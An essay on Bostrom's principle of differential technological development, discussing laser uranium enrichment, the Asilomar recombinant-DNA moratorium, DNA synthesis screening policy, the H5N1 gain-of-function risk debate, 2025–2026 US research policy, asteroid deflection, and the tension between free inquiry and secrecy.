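### Clues to danger before a discovery

Choosing an order requires some idea of what is coming. In Bostrom's original urn, the color of each ball is a complete surprise, so the principle makes no sense there. He therefore gives the balls different textures that correlate with color, so a hand inside the urn gets some warning. He also joins some of the balls with elastic bands, so pulling out one drags others along, and makes the urn long and narrow, because some inventions must come before others. Finally, he has many people reach in at once, hoping for gold, glory and citations.

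The rarer dangerous discoveries are, the more reliable the clues have to be. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 lines of research are dangerous, and that reviewers correctly flag 8 of them but also flag a tenth of the harmless ones. They would flag 107 lines, 99 of them harmless. Banning all 107 would be very wasteful, but looking at them more closely would not be. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real error rates.

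History suggests that the clues about which research will prove dangerous are often poor. Even experts can miss them, as McMillan and Abelson did when they published the first step toward plutonium. Cotton-Barratt adds that when a technology is still far off, working toward a safe version of it looks almost the same as working toward a dangerous one. Von Neumann thought the two could never be separated.

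Bostrom considers some cases clear. He advises researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on methods that would let any individual drastically alter the climate. He tells them to think twice before accelerating enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. He would speed up the development of methods for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs. Most research falls between these extremes, where the principle is little help without a detailed study of the field.

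### Giving up a narrow line of work

Bostrom's main example of research to avoid is laser isotope separation. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a bomb needs a far higher proportion. Today's plants enrich uranium with long rows of centrifuges, which are expensive, take up space and are fairly hard to hide. A laser tuned to excite only uranium-235 could in principle do this with less energy in a smaller building. Bostrom argues that slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for making bomb material easier to produce. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

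The warning signs are unusually clear in this case, but companies have pursued the technology anyway. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina. The American Physical Society had asked the commission to make applicants assess whether their technology would help nuclear weapons spread, and the commission refused. The company never built that plant but now plans one in Kentucky. Its owners would profit from a plant that would expose everyone to the risk of proliferation.

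The size of that risk is uncertain. Several governments worked on laser enrichment for decades and gave up without building a commercial plant, so the skill it requires may itself be a barrier. A working plant would weaken that barrier, partly by showing other countries that the method is profitable.

### Moratoria

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join a moratorium, or temporary halt, on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should still wait.

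Researchers generally seem to have complied. The pause also led to a safety technology. The Asilomar participants wanted some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and other scientists then bred them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next several years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing those guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research.

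Asilomar succeeded where Szilard's plan for fission had failed, partly because the circumstances were more favorable. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. Leaders of the field asked for the pause, the pause was short, and nobody expected to lose a war by observing it. Joliot had much stronger reasons to publish in 1939. Critics of Asilomar object that the scientists discussed only accidents, not weapons or ethics, and that they kept the decision mostly to themselves.

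An informal consensus is easier to break. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, although most experts thought it was far too early for this. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the girls were born. The call not to build mirror bacteria is more likely to be followed for now, because no single laboratory is close to building them.

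### Screening DNA orders

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can stop some dangerous projects by checking what customers order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice in the United States to 2002, when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus chemically. Within a few years, companies had software for voluntary screening.

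In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others screen DNA orders. Software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money, delays some orders and loses others. A supplier that skips it may win the sale, so Gammack wants the government to make screening mandatory.

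Tests have found serious weaknesses in how orders are screened. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a virus would have taken skills that most people lack. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

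In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of their organization, the funder Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies only to suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 percent chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want public rules and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

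In the United States, a 2024 framework required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, but the replacement was late. The old framework's screening standard was still due to change on October 13, 2026, from what a sequence resembles to what it does. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

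The White House published the replacement on November 5, fifteen months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test screening systems itself, instead of accepting suppliers' own assurances.
- Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the customer's laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized.
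- Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Violators can lose their federal funding at once and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

When the policy comes fully into force in October 2027, it will still apply only to people and organizations that take federal money. Privately funded laboratories can keep buying from suppliers that don't screen, and a supplier whose customers are all private has little reason to pay for screening.

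Several specialists welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules leave out machines laboratories already own, and that scientists can modify organisms without ordering new DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. Her proposal fits the principle because screening only slows an attacker, and the delay is most useful if somebody uses it to build defenses.

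Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one of them in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require every gene supplier to screen (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American law can't bind a foreign supplier that sells only at home, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep access to American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

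### Review before funding or publication

A reviewer who reads a proposal before the work starts can still prevent a dangerous result, while a journal editor sees the result only after a laboratory has produced it. By then the authors have usually told colleagues and perhaps a conference audience, and rejecting the paper doesn't destroy any organism they made. The weakness of early review is that the reviewer has to predict what an experiment will find.

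A funder also has more power than an editor. Authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, but most academic biologists can't work without grants. Companies and rich individuals can ignore funders, though, if they pay for their own research.

Both kinds of review depend on somebody recognizing the danger, and the people who understand an experiment best usually want to do it. Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favor of their own fields and suggests bringing in less prejudiced outsiders. But outsiders may miss technical details, or block a harmless project because its name sounds alarming.

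### Enhancing pathogens to prepare for them

Experiments that create a threat in order to learn how to defend against it are the hardest test of the principle. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that they could make the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. The scientists wanted to find out whether it could come to spread easily, so that health officials would recognize the warning signs in wild viruses and prepare vaccines early.

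In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the research, which they eventually extended to a year. After seeing revised manuscripts in March 2012, the board reversed its position and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, though the Dutch government first required Fouchier to get an export license to send his abroad.

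The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger in 2014. American records for high-containment laboratories showed four infections among workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Using models of how influenza spreads, they put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a global outbreak for each year that one laboratory does such work. If a third of humanity caught the virus and 1 to 60 percent of those infected died, the pandemic would kill between about 20 million and 1.4 billion people. They therefore estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

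Fouchier answered in 2015 that they had used the wrong data, because the recorded infections involved other germs in laboratories with fewer precautions than his. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and protective suits, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would have gone into quarantine and taken antiviral drugs after an accident. He multiplied the effects of these measures and concluded that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He also pointed out that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died.

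The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, and nearly all of the difference comes from the first two steps.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year, from past accidents | Far less, because of extra precautions |
| The infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% | Almost impossible with vaccination, drugs and quarantine |
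| Pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier was right that four infections with other germs are weak evidence about a well-protected influenza laboratory. His own figure is much harder to believe. He multiplied the precautions together as if they fail independently, but a careless or badly run laboratory may neglect several at once. His argument could also be flawed in some other way, a possibility that Ord and colleagues say any safety estimate should include. If there were a one in a million chance of a serious flaw, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure held in that case, the risk would be at least one in 10 billion, more than three times his estimate.

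Whether the research is worth doing depends on which estimate is used. Influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 27 years since 1918. If the average one kills 5 million people (an assumption for this example), the expected toll is about 200,000 deaths a year. Research that adds 2,000 expected deaths would offset them by reducing that toll by 1 percent. Research that adds 1.4 million could not offset them even by preventing every natural influenza pandemic. With Fouchier's figure, almost any benefit would be enough to offset the added deaths.

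The benefits are just as uncertain. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists could check the virus for mutations that earlier experiments had linked to spread in mammals. But the same mutation can have different effects in different strains, and nobody has shown that this knowledge has prevented an outbreak. Lipsitch and another epidemiologist, Alison Galvani, argued in 2014 that safer work, such as research on vaccines against many strains at once, would do more good. The principle favors funding that work first, because it improves defenses without anyone having to agree on accident rates.

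### American policy from 2014 to 2026

In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control admitted that its staff had mishandled anthrax and shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such work is called gain-of-function research, a vague term that can cover any experiment that gives an organism a new ability. The government commissioned a risk assessment, which compared types of experiment but gave no overall probability of a pandemic, largely because there was little good data on accidents.

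NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create a pandemic pathogen. The reviewers examined only a few projects in the following years, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and critics complained that they met in secret. Then the unresolved question of whether COVID came from a laboratory in Wuhan made the subject far more political.

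A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a stricter policy within 120 days. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including studies of tuberculosis. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

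The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks certain outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be severe. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson, a longtime opponent of such experiments, reads the policy as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

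Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still be funded. The lead scientist must first assess each proposal and declare in writing whether it might lead to one. If so, the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a new federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report on its recommendations every year. Anyone who accidentally produces a forbidden result must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

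The review depends heavily on what scientists say about their own work. The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, so a false one has at least a 75 percent chance of escaping this check. The funding agency also reads the declarations for any proposal it is considering funding. A scientist who deliberately lies can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, but that penalty won't help with a danger nobody noticed.

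Microbiologists objected mainly to the breadth of the ban. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and Allen Segal, one of the society's officers, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy permits the development of essential medical products. It also has a confusing footnote, with an instruction to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm even for research that the main text rules out "in any circumstance". Scientists who can't tell which research is banned may avoid harmless studies that resemble it.

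The ban also does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must report such work, and the government says that stopping it would require a new law. Scientists may still design dangerous organisms on a computer, as long as they don't propose to make them and the project doesn't involve a country or organization on a government list. Allowing this is reasonable if the aim is to prevent accidents, since a design can't infect anybody, but a published design could still help someone else make the organism.

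Federal agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The United States has changed its rules repeatedly over twelve years without settling the dispute about how dangerous the experiments are.

### Asteroid deflection

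Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described a similar problem in 1994. A country that can push an asteroid away from the earth can also push a harmless one toward it, and many more asteroids pass near the earth than hit it. Large impacts are so rare, perhaps one in several hundred thousand years for an asteroid a kilometer wide, that Sagan and Ostro thought misuse might be the greater danger. They wanted astronomers to find and track the asteroids first and leave deflection until someone needed it, an approach now called differential technological development. Surveys have since found nearly all the near-earth asteroids of that size and none that will hit in the next century. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Aiming an asteroid at a city would be much harder. It would take years, and other countries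 could watch it happen through telescopes, so asteroids would make poor weapons for now. But searching first makes sense however likely misuse is, because the telescopes used to find asteroids can't divert them.

### Free inquiry and secrecy

All of these measures restrict what scientists may do or publish, and Bostrom ends his 2011 paper with two opposite responses to such restrictions. The first is to give up an unconditional commitment to pursuing knowledge because of its dangers. A motto like Harvard's "Veritas" would then look naive, even reckless. People from outside a field would help decide which areas to promote, leave alone or obstruct. Science would no longer be seen as producing benefits only when left alone, and democratic institutions would have more say in its direction.

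The second response is that free inquiry has brought enormous benefits and that attempts to control it are themselves dangerous. Its supporters can admit that some true information does harm, as long as they believe people are better off overall when free inquiry has no exceptions. Bostrom does not choose between the two responses, and says it isn't easy to work out which has more to recommend it.

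The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for openness in a short essay, "The Weapon of Openness". He observed that people inside secret institutions gain status from access to deeper secrets, and that this access is the main source of power for many of them, so they naturally come to see publication as a threat to national security. He claimed that even a country that cared only about its military strength would be better off being open, at least in peacetime, whether or not its rivals were. Bostrom agrees that secrecy breeds corruption and that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

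The history of biological weapons partly supports Kantrowitz. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secret programs separated their scientists and received false reports. Secrecy seems to have helped in 1940, when Fermi withheld his carbon measurement while the United States was still at peace, but one success doesn't refute a claim about secrecy's overall effect. Kantrowitz was mainly comparing a country's strength with its rivals', so his argument is weaker for information that would let individuals hurt everybody. A country could gain from open science in general and still lose by publishing instructions for starting a pandemic.

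His warning about insiders also applies to today's safeguards. If the public doesn't know which DNA suppliers fail to screen, attackers don't know either, but the suppliers escape embarrassment and lawmakers can't see how bad the problem is. Independent tests by NIST could reduce this tradeoff, because officials would see each company's results and the public could see the averages.

Bostrom suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to truth may itself be an information hazard, of the kind he calls a norm hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are valuable and fragile. If scientists make exceptions whenever honesty seems dangerous, others may learn to do the same when honesty is merely inconvenient. For example, a government that has censored a pathogen study might next censor embarrassing statistics.

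The size of this danger probably depends on the kind of restriction. A funder who chooses a vaccine project over a riskier one doesn't ask anyone to conceal or misstate anything, and Bostrom mentions investing less in certain research as an alternative to suppressing it. If a journal openly omits some methods, readers know that something is missing. A false cover story does much more damage, because readers can no longer trust the rest of what they read. Most differential technological development could work through funding, which strains these norms least.

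Exceptions also don't have to spread. Physicists went back to publishing most of their work after 1945, and biologists resumed nearly all recombinant DNA research after Asilomar. Both exceptions covered a fairly definite subject and addressed a temporary problem. The 2026 policy on pathogen research, however, replaces lists of named agents with a general judgment about risk, and it has no end date, although the White House must review it at least every four years.
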